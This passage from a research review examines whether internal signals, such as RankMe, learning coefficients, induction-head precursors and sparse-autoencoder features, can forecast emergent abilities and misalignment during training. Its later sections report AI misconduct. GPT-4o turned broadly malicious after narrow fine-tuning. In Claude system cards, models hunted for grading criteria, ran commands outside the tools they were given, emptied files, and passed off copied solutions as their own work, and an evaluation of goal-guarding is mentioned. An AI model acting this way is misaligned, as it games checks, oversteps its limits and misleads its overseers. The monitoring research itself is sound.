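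RankMe may also miss changes that matter, because it depends heavily on the strongest directions. Li and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's accuracy on a science quiz stayed at about 85% when they removed the ten strongest directions, but fell to 23% when they kept only those ten. Much of the information the model needed was therefore spread over weaker directions.

More specific measures can do better. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines how a 7B OLMo-2 model finds a fact about one of several people described in a text. The finished model identifies the person partly by order of mention. After 17 billion tokens of training, a pattern based on this order already explained 29% of the variance in the relevant activations, but the model picked the right fact only 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing among four. This is good evidence that an internal change came before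 a behavioral one in a fairly large language model. But it comes from ten checkpoints of a single run, and the researchers used the finished model to choose the layer in which they measured the pattern.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient describes how freely the weights can change before the loss rises. It is the exponent λ in a scaling law for *V*, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, *V* shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

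With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε. Their volume is 2ε^(1/2), so the coefficient λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, it is flatter near the minimum, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unaffected, so researchers also use it to measure how simple the model's current solution is. They can't compute the volume directly for a real network, so they estimate the coefficient by moving the weights randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

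In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this coefficient in a language model with 3 million parameters and a much smaller model trained on linear regression problems. They divided training into stages wherever the coefficient's curve leveled off. In the language model, these stages matched recognizable changes. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, and from then until step 6,500 it learned common short phrases. Previous-token heads formed next, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

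In Billa's experiment, the coefficient changed at the same time as behavior for 23 of the 24 abilities and after it for the other one. Billa estimated the coefficient only on the smallest model, so the experiment can't show whether this timing depends on model size.

Billa says the earlier study found that the coefficient changed before behavior did, and proposes that the difference comes from the training setup. When a model learns many tasks at once, the coefficient reflects their combined loss, and the activations have to reorganize before that loss changes shape. The coefficient might give a clearer signal in a model that learns one task.

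This is plausible, but Billa trained no single-task models to check it, and a language model trained on varied text is an odd example of single-task learning. The results also may not conflict. Hoogland and colleagues write that their stages "coincide" with changes in structure and behavior, which is what Billa found too. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) similarly reports that the coefficient tracks the start of generalization in grokking, which is a single-task setting.

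Hoogland and colleagues' method also relies on hindsight. They smoothed the finished curve before looking for places where it leveled off, and a developer can't tell that a curve has only paused until it starts moving again. Using a different measure, they found that the heads that would later carry out induction began to work together before step 6,500, ahead of any measurable change in the model's outputs. But they had to know which heads ended up forming the mechanism to know which ones to watch.

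The coefficient's main advantage is that researchers can compute it without understanding an ability or even suspecting that the model has it. It could therefore help them notice unexpected changes, although Hoogland and colleagues expect only large ones to show up, and researchers would still have to work out what had changed.

### Forecasts from the training settings

For induction heads, a developer can make a reasonable forecast before training starts and without looking inside the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It uses only the batch size *B*, which is the number of text sequences in each weight update, and the context size *C*, which is the number of tokens in each sequence:

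updates until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Three runs with these settings and different random seeds averaged about 3,200. Model size made no significant difference.

The correlation between predicted and observed timing was 0.986 when Aoyama and colleagues measured time in tokens. That figure is slightly inflated. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by *B* and *C*, so the prediction and the observation share a factor that varies enormously across the 35 models. A stricter check was to fit the formula on 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation. All the models had already finished training, so this was a backtest.

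The formula gives two runs with the same settings the same date, so it can't show which will develop induction heads first. Howe points out that an internal signal might be able to. Still, the formula is a demanding baseline for predicting induction heads from a model's internals. A signal that predicts timing across different settings may only be recovering information the developer already had when she chose the batch size.

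Aoyama and colleagues also show that the choice of behavioral score can make an internal signal appear to improve before behavior does. In a sample run, the prefix-matching score rose a little earlier than the model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences. But the average rank of the correct token, a smoother score computed from the same outputs, improved at about the same time as prefix matching.

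Their experiments also suggest ways to build blocked runs. Induction heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. They also did not form when a token that reappeared was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time, even if tokens reappeared often.

Training settings matter just as much in grokking. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) describes a label-free signal that compares how tightly a set of clusters fits the hidden states with the level at which the clusters should start to separate. In a network learning modular arithmetic, the signal crossed that level within about 40 steps, but test accuracy did not move until some 8,400 steps later. Halving the weight decay made this delay about 2.3 times as long. Three runs without weight decay never generalized, although according to Yang's theory they had crossed the same level, so an alarm set at the crossing would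 have been false in all three.

### Measurements of the present

Some studies of checkpoints describe their results as predictions but estimate a checkpoint's current performance rather than forecast later performance. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate whether a checkpoint of the 7B OLMo3 model would answer a given question correctly. The probes use the activations that the question produces, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. This cut the time for an evaluation from about an hour to three minutes. The probes' average score for separating questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong was above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

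Liu and colleagues report that probes trained on earlier checkpoints can predict the performance of later ones. A developer can therefore reuse an old probe to estimate what a new checkpoint can do, but only once that checkpoint exists. Training a probe also requires examples of both success and failure, so a checkpoint that fails every question would provide little to train on. Probes help forecasting indirectly, because evaluations that take less compute let developers test more checkpoints and determine more precisely when abilities emerge.

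Feature tracking gives a more detailed account of how an ability developed, but it is also retrospective. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how three language models with about a billion parameters each learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained a crosscoder, which finds a single set of features for several checkpoints at once, because features from separate sparse autoencoders would be hard to match across checkpoints. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to correct answers at each checkpoint.

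In Pythia-1B, some features that mattered after 1 billion tokens responded to particular word endings, such as "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had become important. These features describe the model in much more detail than a single number like RankMe. But Bayazit and colleagues chose these checkpoints because they had already seen accuracy or activations shift there, and they trained the crosscoder on the finished model along with the earlier ones. A developer whose model had trained on only 1 billion tokens couldn't have built that crosscoder. In OLMo-1B, the activations also kept changing long after accuracy had mostly leveled off at 33 billion tokens, so an alarm based on change alone would have kept going off even though little improvement followed.

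A monitor designed to give a warning can still have zero lead time. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for broadly harmful behavior that can develop while a model trains on narrow data. The alarm and the behavior both crossed the same 6% threshold in 24 cases. The alarm came before the behavior in four cases, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. Such a monitor could still help a developer stop a bad training run quickly, but the behavior would usually have appeared by the time the alarm went off.

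## Predictions registered before small training runs

Howe ran the fullest prospective test of an internal signal so far, fixing the alarm, the predicted interval and the pass mark before training the models that would decide the result. The forecasts passed three of these blind tests. But the simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs in a language designed to cause false alarms, and a promising probe failed when Howe tried to confirm it.

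### Thirty runs that differed only in their seeds

Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language. A fixed table sets how likely each token is to follow the current one, and passages often repeat later in the same text. To predict the repeats well, a model needs induction heads. In Howe's initial design, models could find the repeats by position alone, so the final version varies the distance between a passage and its copy.

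The event occurs when the copy advantage reaches 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The copy advantage measures how much a model's predictions improve when it has already seen a sequence. A gain of 2 nats means the model gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability.

Howe based the alarm on the previous-token head, which the induction head depends on. Each head in the first layer is scored by the share of its attention that it gives to the token just before the current one. The alarm goes off when the highest score in that layer reaches 0.10.

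In the 30 runs, the events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The internal signal's alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to the event. The alarm's timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with that of the events (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The loss alarm matched this correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps. Howe had registered a comparison based on correlation alone, and the internal signal did not beat the loss curve on that measure. Howe reports this as a failure and now gives correlation and lead time together.

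A constant forecast would also have done fairly well. Someone who knew from earlier runs that these settings produce induction at around step 6,500 could have predicted that step before training began and been within 900 steps for every seed. The alarm narrows the range from 1,750 steps to 300, but by then about 85% of the steps before induction have passed.

Howe set the width of the interval with split conformal prediction. This method measures how far the forecast "alarm plus 975 steps" missed in 15 of the runs, then makes the interval wide enough to cover most of those misses. If new runs resemble the old ones, the interval should contain about 90% of their events. It contained all 15 of the remaining events, but these came from the same configuration as the runs used to set its width.

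### Two blind tests of a fixed gap

For the first blind test, Howe registered the complete rule: the alarm goes off at a score of 0.10, and the event follows 825 to 1,125 steps later. The rule would pass if at least seven of the ten events fell inside that interval. All ten did, in new runs that used a wider model and less repetition.

For the second test, Howe returned to the original model size and generated a new table of token probabilities. The result was the same kind of language with different probabilities, although Howe describes it as "an entirely different language". Nine of the ten events fell inside the 90% interval, which is the expected proportion.

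Howe had expected the fixed gap to be the weakest part of the rule, and a later experiment on the gap's cause confirmed this. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 975 steps then becomes about 2,200, so the event arrives more than a thousand steps after the predicted interval ends. The rule had passed both blind tests because the change made in each had little effect on how long induction took to form.

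### From a fixed gap to a ratio

When induction took longer to form, the gap grew roughly in proportion. Across 80 runs covering all the configurations tried so far, the alarm came a median of 84.3% of the way to the event. The middle half of the runs lay between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the full range was 73.9% to 89.8%. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives Howe's replacement rule:

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

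An alarm at step 5,000 therefore predicts an event at about step 5,950. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. Howe registered a prediction that the event would occur at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, then trained five new models at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. The event fell within the predicted range in all five models.

| Blind test | What changed | Registered interval | Events inside | False alarms in blocked runs |
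|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider model, less repetition | 825–1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second | New table of token probabilities | 825–1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third | New learning rate | 1.11–1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | None |

The third test was easier to pass than it looks in the table, because the ratio rule gives an interval of 1,375 steps for an alarm at step 5,500, compared with 300 under the old rule. The five individual ratios are better evidence than the pass itself, since they all lay between 1.160 and 1.226, close to the predicted 1.19.

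Howe doesn't know why the alarm comes about five-sixths of the way to the event. One suggestion is that induction competes with other patterns in the data for the model's weight updates, which would lengthen the whole process in proportion. It is also unclear whether the ratio would hold for other abilities or kinds of network.

### A language designed to cause false alarms

In the simpler languages, the alarm never went off on blocked runs. Howe blocked most of these runs by removing all repetition from the training text, and others by using one-layer models, which can't form induction heads. Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form even without repetition and cause false alarms. But it didn't form, and its score never rose above 0.061 in the ten original runs without repetition. Unless the text repeats, the current token in these languages is enough to predict the next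 one as well as possible, so a model gains nothing by looking one token further back.

Howe then built a language in which the previous token determines which next-token probabilities apply, so a previous-token head improves predictions whether or not anything repeats. Howe registered the prediction that the alarm would fail in this language, and it did, going off in all ten blocked runs between steps 650 and 4,400. A model needs a previous-token head for induction, but it can also form one for an unrelated purpose. If Howe had tested blocked runs only in the simpler languages, the tests would have shown no false alarms.

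*The Kinetics of Training* describes another way this alarm can mislead. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, induction formed readily when the researcher mixed repeated passages into ordinary text early in training. When the model first trained on ordinary text alone for 3,600 steps, the same mixture did not produce induction within another 4,400 steps. The previous-token head had kept growing during those 3,600 steps, and the validation loss had kept falling. An alarm based on that head would probably have falsely predicted induction.

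To repair the alarm, Howe combined the circuit signal with a behavioral one. The new alarm goes off only if, at the same evaluation, the previous-token score is high and the model shows some early improvement at copying. In a blocked run, the head may form, but copying doesn't improve with it. The behavioral signal wasn't reliable by itself either, since it briefly went off too early in two of the ten runs that did learn to copy. The combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked runs in the new language or in the ten original runs without repetition. It also put the ten successful runs in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

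With this repair, the developer also needs a behavioral test on which the model has already started to improve. That test may have determined when the alarm went off. In every one of the 80 runs, the alarm came at least 73.9% of the way to the event, so an alarm that came 1,900 steps before the event must have come after step 5,000. In the blocked runs, the head had passed its threshold by step 4,400 at the latest. If it formed equally early in the successful runs, the combined alarm went off only when the copying score began to rise. This alarm would give no warning of an ability whose score stays at zero until it jumps.

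### The label-free probe and other failures in grokking

Before turning to language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 existing runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Howe had altered the training in some of these runs, which moved the jump in test accuracy by a factor of up to about 100.

One candidate was a label-free probe, which looks for changes in the structure of a network's activations without using the correct answers. It first appeared to give a lead of 34,200 steps, but in a registered confirmation it gave a positive signal in new blocked runs. Howe examined the runs one by one and found that the probe was mostly detecting which networks had received altered training, rather than which were about to generalize.

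Another forecaster combined several signals. On ordinary digit-recognition runs, its median lead was 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, and its false-alarm rate was low. But it relied partly on the overall size of the weights, and when Howe applied it to runs that held the weights at a fixed size, its median lead fell to zero. The features that had prevented false alarms in blocked runs were the ones that stopped working when the training method changed. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 16,400 steps of warning in the fixed-size runs, although it was more prone to false alarms elsewhere.

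Howe partly solved this by also requiring the weights to be within a range where generalization was possible, a condition based on earlier research into grokking. This version kept a lead of 12,400 steps under the altered training. Thresholds fitted to digit recognition still failed on arithmetic, and vice versa. In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%, because the blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than the successful runs did before generalizing.

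### Public checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo

Howe also tested the alarm on models that other groups had trained. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head formed first. After 1.07 billion tokens, its score was about 0.37, roughly ten times its starting level, while the copy advantage was only 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage had reached 9.7 nats. The head gave an earlier warning than the best loss alarm in four of the five sets. Howe had registered a prediction here too, and both parts of it were wrong. The head led by more than expected, and the loss alarm did better than expected.

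In backtests on two generations of OLMo models, Howe registered the thresholds before examining the checkpoints, and all the predictions held. The first OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43 after 8 billion tokens, when its copy advantage was still below the 2-nat threshold. The copy advantage passed that threshold by 12 billion tokens. OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 and no copy advantage after 1 billion tokens. The next checkpoint Howe used came after 21 billion tokens, when the copying ability was already present, so the signal could have preceded the ability by anything up to 20 billion tokens.

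These checkpoints can't show whether the alarm distinguishes runs that pass the copying threshold early from runs that pass it late. The five Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes, and all passed the threshold at the same checkpoint. An internal signal therefore could not have improved on predicting that checkpoint for every model. Howe attributes the lack of variation to there being only one public run per configuration.

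Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine additional seeds for each of five Pythia sizes in *PolyPythias*. That makes ten runs per size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, but the checkpoints are too far apart for this purpose. The relevant ones are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. If induction formed at around step 750 and varied between seeds as much as it did in Howe's 30 runs, it would form between about steps 650 and 860 in every run, and the checkpoints would show no difference in timing.

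### The ratio in a second study

*The Kinetics of Training* comes closest to independently supporting the ratio rule. It used the same precursor head but defined both crossings differently, as the steps at which the previous-token and induction scores reached 0.5. In five Pythia models, the induction score crossed at 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token score did. The researcher then fixed this ratio and used it to predict the induction crossing in six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25%, with a median error of 5%. The ratio in OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and training data, was 1.244.

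The Pythia result is less impressive than its 5% error makes it look. There were no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the researcher had to estimate the crossing times by interpolating. The Pythia models also tend to develop induction at about the same point in training, so using one model's timing to predict the next's would probably have worked well too. OLMo-1B is better evidence, but it is only one model. All of these models had finished training before the researcher tested the rule.

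The study also offers a theory of why the ratio should be constant. It treats the formation of a circuit as a chance event in which every missing part has to line up at once. Each extra part then multiplies the average wait by the same factor, written e^β, and a circuit with K parts takes

e^(β(K − 1))

times as long to form as a single part. Induction has two parts, so K is 2, and a β of about 0.22 gives the measured ratio of 1.24. For a four-part circuit with the same β, the ratio would be about 1.9, which would mean a much longer warning. The study reports a measured ratio of 2.1 for one such circuit, but it made that comparison after the fact.

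The derivation assumes that the wait for success is memoryless, meaning that a model that has trained for a long time without success is no closer to it than one that has just started. Such waits vary enormously between runs, and the timing in Howe's 30 runs was far too regular to fit that pattern. The theory might still describe circuits that are harder to form, but it doesn't explain the regularity that made Howe's forecasts work.

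### Random timing and forecasts within a run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the idea that the time at which a model learns a capability is predictable. The paper tested the ten Pythia seeds at each model size on individual prompts, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Models of the same size learned the task at very different times, and some of the smallest never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

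Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that succeeded and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint apparently had everything the task required except the right attention patterns.

*The Kinetics of Training* presents its own forecasts as a counterexample to this work, but the two results are compatible. The random seed can make it impossible to predict from the training settings when an ability will appear, while an internal signal still allows a forecast once part of the mechanism has formed. Howe's 30 runs show this. A harder problem for forecasters is that the attention patterns in Baherwani and colleagues' examples appeared between the same two checkpoints as the ability, so any lead was too short to see. Even so, these runs would make a better backtest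 than induction does, because the events are spread over much more of training. The seeds that never learned the task would also let forecasters count false alarms.

There may be little hope of extending the warning by looking for an earlier sign of the previous-token head. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analyzed a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the standard kind in transformers, their theory predicts that the favored attention pattern jumps abruptly once there is enough training data, and the networks they trained behaved the same way. With a simplified linear form of attention, the pattern developed gradually. The theory describes how the pattern changes with the amount of training data, not over the steps of a single run, so it doesn't rule out an earlier signal, but it does give a reason to expect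 that the head could appear as suddenly as the ability it is supposed to predict.

### One author, one ability

Howe's blind tests cover one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. One person did all the work on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 3080. Each test changed only one or two things. With five or ten runs per test, the true success rate could be well below the observed one. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a critique.

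Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository, where each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old prediction would alter every later fingerprint. This protects well against quiet revisions, but Howe controls the repository, and no outside body holds a copy. Registration also can't rule out that someone ran an experiment privately before registering the prediction, which would be easy with models this small. Nothing suggests that Howe did this, and the number of published failures makes it less likely. Four of the conditions Howe had set in advance for abandoning a claim were met, and several other registered predictions failed.

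### Two registered predictions about what models represent

A study posted to the online forum LessWrong in June 2026 gives a simpler example of what registration prevents. It tested the hypothesis that a small transformer represents a fact about its input in its activations if, and only if, it needs that fact to predict the next token. Results in several areas, including board games and music, seemed to fit. For two new areas, the author put numerical predictions in a public repository before training the models.

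In one experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned to write paths through mazes. Predicting the next step requires the current position and the goal, but not the starting position. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting position would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one. Its accuracy was 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.152, larger than predicted.

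Because the limit was already public, the author could not call 0.152 a small effect or decide afterwards that the limit should have been 0.20, and had to weaken the hypothesis. The new version allowed for a second process, in which attention carries facts forward from particular places in the input whether or not the model needs them. It still predicted that facts the model would have to work out for itself would be absent if the model had no use for them.

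The author registered this version before testing it on records of requests to a web server. As predicted, the model retained the size of the first response, with a gap of 0.168. The author also predicted that the model would not keep a running count of large responses, but the gap there was 0.29. Because the count tends to rise during a session, the probe might have been detecting only how far the session had progressed. After the author controlled for this, the gap was still 0.22, more than twice the limit. The author concluded that the broader hypothesis had failed and gave the remaining claim about carried-forward facts only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test.

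These predictions were about what trained models contain, so they didn't test an alarm or its lead time. They still matter for alarms that rely on probes, because the maze model represented a starting position it didn't need. A probe can therefore find information that the model isn't using for the task, and an alarm based on such a probe could go off for the same reason that Howe's did in the language designed to cause a false alarm.

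### A known circuit and a general measure

The previous-token head gave warning in Pythia models where RankMe, the general measure of how many directions a model's activations use, mostly gave none. The comparison is imperfect because the two signals covered different tasks. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) also reports a positive result for RankMe on a difficult logic task. In the 2.8B Pythia model, RankMe fell and recovered within the first 1,000 steps, about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve the task.

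That lead is much longer than any of Howe's, but it would be hard to use. RankMe fell and partly recovered in a similar way early in training on every set of prompts. The 410M model also showed the pattern on the logic task, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. Anyone using the pattern as an alarm would have been warned of an ability that the smaller model never reliably gained.

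The previous-token head was a better signal because researchers already knew how induction works and which part of it forms first. For most of the abilities that worry developers, nobody has identified the part that forms first, and Howe's method can only test a precursor that someone has already proposed.

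## What developers have published from inside their largest models

Only the developer of a frontier model has its checkpoints, so nobody else can repeat Howe's experiment on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements from inside large models that cover part of that experiment. OpenAI found a feature that became more active in models that still passed a test for harmful behavior, and Anthropic tracks internal signals while it trains its Claude models. Neither company presents these results as a forecast of a capability. Developers have forecast loss and benchmark scores for large runs, but by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models or from earlier in the same run.

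### A "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misalignment inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice causes misalignment, just as training on bad code does. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. They asked each model 44 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The misalignment score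 is the percentage of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

They then compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen. They averaged the increases over nine misaligned models and kept 1,000 features that had risen strongly.
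3. They steered the model with each of these features, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. They looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when added and made the misaligned models behave when subtracted.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and read the texts that activated them most.

The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Steering GPT-4o with this feature made it answer like a comically evil character. The increase in the feature's activation after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fields they examined. The steering results are good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behavior. No one has shown as much for a general measure such as RankMe.

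### The rise at 5% bad data

Wang and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong for health advice, and once 75% were bad for code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially with 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still 0%. They suggest that monitoring such features could reveal undesirable behavior earlier than a standard evaluation does.

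"Earlier" here means at a lower percentage of bad data. The researchers ran a separate fine-tune for each percentage and measured the feature after it had finished. The experiment shows that the feature is more sensitive than the 44 questions, but it does not show whether the feature rises sooner during training. In a single run with 25% bad health advice, the feature and the score might rise at the same step.

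The rise at 5% would count as a false alarm, because that model finished training with a score of 0%. But the test may have missed something, since a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 answers would probably pass it. Another of the study's models suggests the same. After training that rewarded cheating on coding problems, it also scored 0% on the 44 questions while the toxic persona feature rose, yet other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A much larger set of questions could show whether the 5% models had changed in a similar way.

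The choice of feature also depended on hindsight. Wang and colleagues ranked the features using models they knew to be misaligned and questions they knew would reveal it. Someone looking for an unknown problem would have neither. The researchers partly tested how much this mattered by ranking the features again on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm still ranked in the top 100. This is encouraging because a person could look through 100 features and might well notice one that responds to villains. But the steering step still needs questions that bring out the bad behavior, and the researchers don't know how well it would work without them.

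They also point out that this was a fairly easy case. A grader could readily spot the behavior, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the features behind the misalignment were likely to be among those that changed most. In a long post-training process with many kinds of data, the same features might not stand out.

Now that the feature is known, a developer could register a threshold for it and track it through a new fine-tune of GPT-4o. For a different model, the developer would first have to train a new autoencoder and find the matching feature. The study's reinforcement learning runs would suit this kind of test. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad advice, it became more misaligned as training went on.

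The checkpoints would need to be close together. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps returned it almost completely to normal, and misalignment might set in just as quickly. The test would also need a baseline, such as reading the models' written reasoning. The misaligned o3-mini models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" there, which might have given a developer as much warning as the internal signal.

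### Monitoring Claude during reinforcement learning

Anthropic has gone further in tracking internal signals throughout the training of a frontier model. It describes the method in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers Anthropic's first use of this monitoring at scale.

Anthropic began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behavior, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task). For each concept, an automated process wrote pairs of contrasting texts and found the sparse autoencoder features that distinguished them. During post-training, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if that value was in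 the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

This is closer to a prospective test than the persona study was in one respect, because Anthropic specified most of the concepts before it saw the transcripts. However, Anthropic also added features that stood out during the investigation, and it trained the autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training, which meant the autoencoder could not be trained until that snapshot existed.

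The card gives three examples of what the monitoring found. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security were active as the model found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given. In the third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, and a feature for guilt was active while it considered emptying them instead, which it then did.

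These examples are useful to a developer, and Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring uncovered. But in each case the feature was active while the model planned or carried out the action, so it did not indicate what a later checkpoint would do. Anthropic reports no forecast and no false-alarm rate. The 99th percentile threshold is used to choose which transcripts to read. If a developer monitored 20 unrelated features this way, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would pass at least one threshold.

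Fixing problems also makes the monitoring harder to assess. Once developers change the training in response to an alarm, they can't find out whether the behavior would have developed without the change.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic did find internal changes that preceded behavior, though only within a single session. Just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete, activations associated with positive emotions were higher, and those associated with frustration or careful thinking were lower, than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, so the link seems to be causal. A monitor could perhaps use these signals to stop an action, but they would not help a developer predict which abilities or habits the next month of training will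 bring.

Anthropic also reports two findings that would complicate any alarm based on these features. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model more likely to refuse a dangerous action, apparently because the feature also represents the action as wrong. A rise in the feature could therefore accompany either more or less bad behavior. The effects of individual features also often changed over the course of post-training, so a threshold set at an early checkpoint could indicate something different at a later one.

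### Grader awareness across snapshots

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, described much wider monitoring. Anthropic ran probes on every reinforcement learning transcript for most of post-training. It also studied grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model represents its work as something a grader will score. This study came closer to measuring a lead time.

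The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at one token into a short text description. Anthropic generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each coding transcript and had Claude judge whether they showed awareness of a grader. It separated cases where the model only represented that a grader existed from cases where it seemed to be working out how to satisfy one. A behavioral monitor also searched the model's written reasoning for references to instructions that were not in the task, which may be another sign of grader awareness.

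Anthropic applied all three measures to successive snapshots. All three rose during training in the coding environments where graders were easiest to exploit. The behavioral monitor flagged far fewer transcripts than the internal measures did. Anthropic did not change training in response to concerns about grader awareness, so no such change interrupted the trend.

To measure lead time, a researcher needs an internal curve and a behavioral curve from the same training process. Anthropic does not say which rose first, though, and it set no threshold for either. The internal measures' higher counts don't show which rose first, because a measure that flags more transcripts throughout will pass any low threshold sooner, just as lowering the threshold for the invented carry score lengthened its lead. Anthropic also warns that the autoencoder's output can include fabrications, and that the version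 of the model it studied differed from the one it released.

Probably no one could have chosen the right signal in advance. Anthropic tried but failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoder features, the method it had used for Mythos Preview. It suspects that its autoencoders had no suitable feature or that its way of interpreting features missed it. An alarm set in advance on those features would not have gone off as grader awareness increased. Probes can also detect things their names don't suggest. A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model copied a reference solution from a project's history and presented the work as ordinary engineering.

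Two of Anthropic's later system cards report internal measurements made for other purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from late June, tested whether probes for evaluation awareness could tell Anthropic's staged tests from real coding sessions. They could when the scenario was entirely invented, but not when Anthropic had built it from a real session. This compares kinds of test, not stages of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated investigator that examined the model's activations on transcripts flagged by behavioral monitoring, mostly from an early snapshot. The analysis could help explain bad behavior, but it could not have given advance warning of it, because it began only after monitoring had flagged the behavior.

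### Habits and abilities

Nearly all of these signals concern a model's dispositions (what it tends to do) rather than its capabilities (what it can do). The same is true of another addition to Anthropic's tests, an evaluation of goal-guarding, in which a model tries to keep training from changing its goals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card from November, lists this evaluation.

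A disposition can appear without the model learning anything new. Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o probably learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones, when it first trained on text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then made it imitate the bad ones more. On this account, the toxic persona feature measures how strongly a model is using an ability to imitate that it already had.

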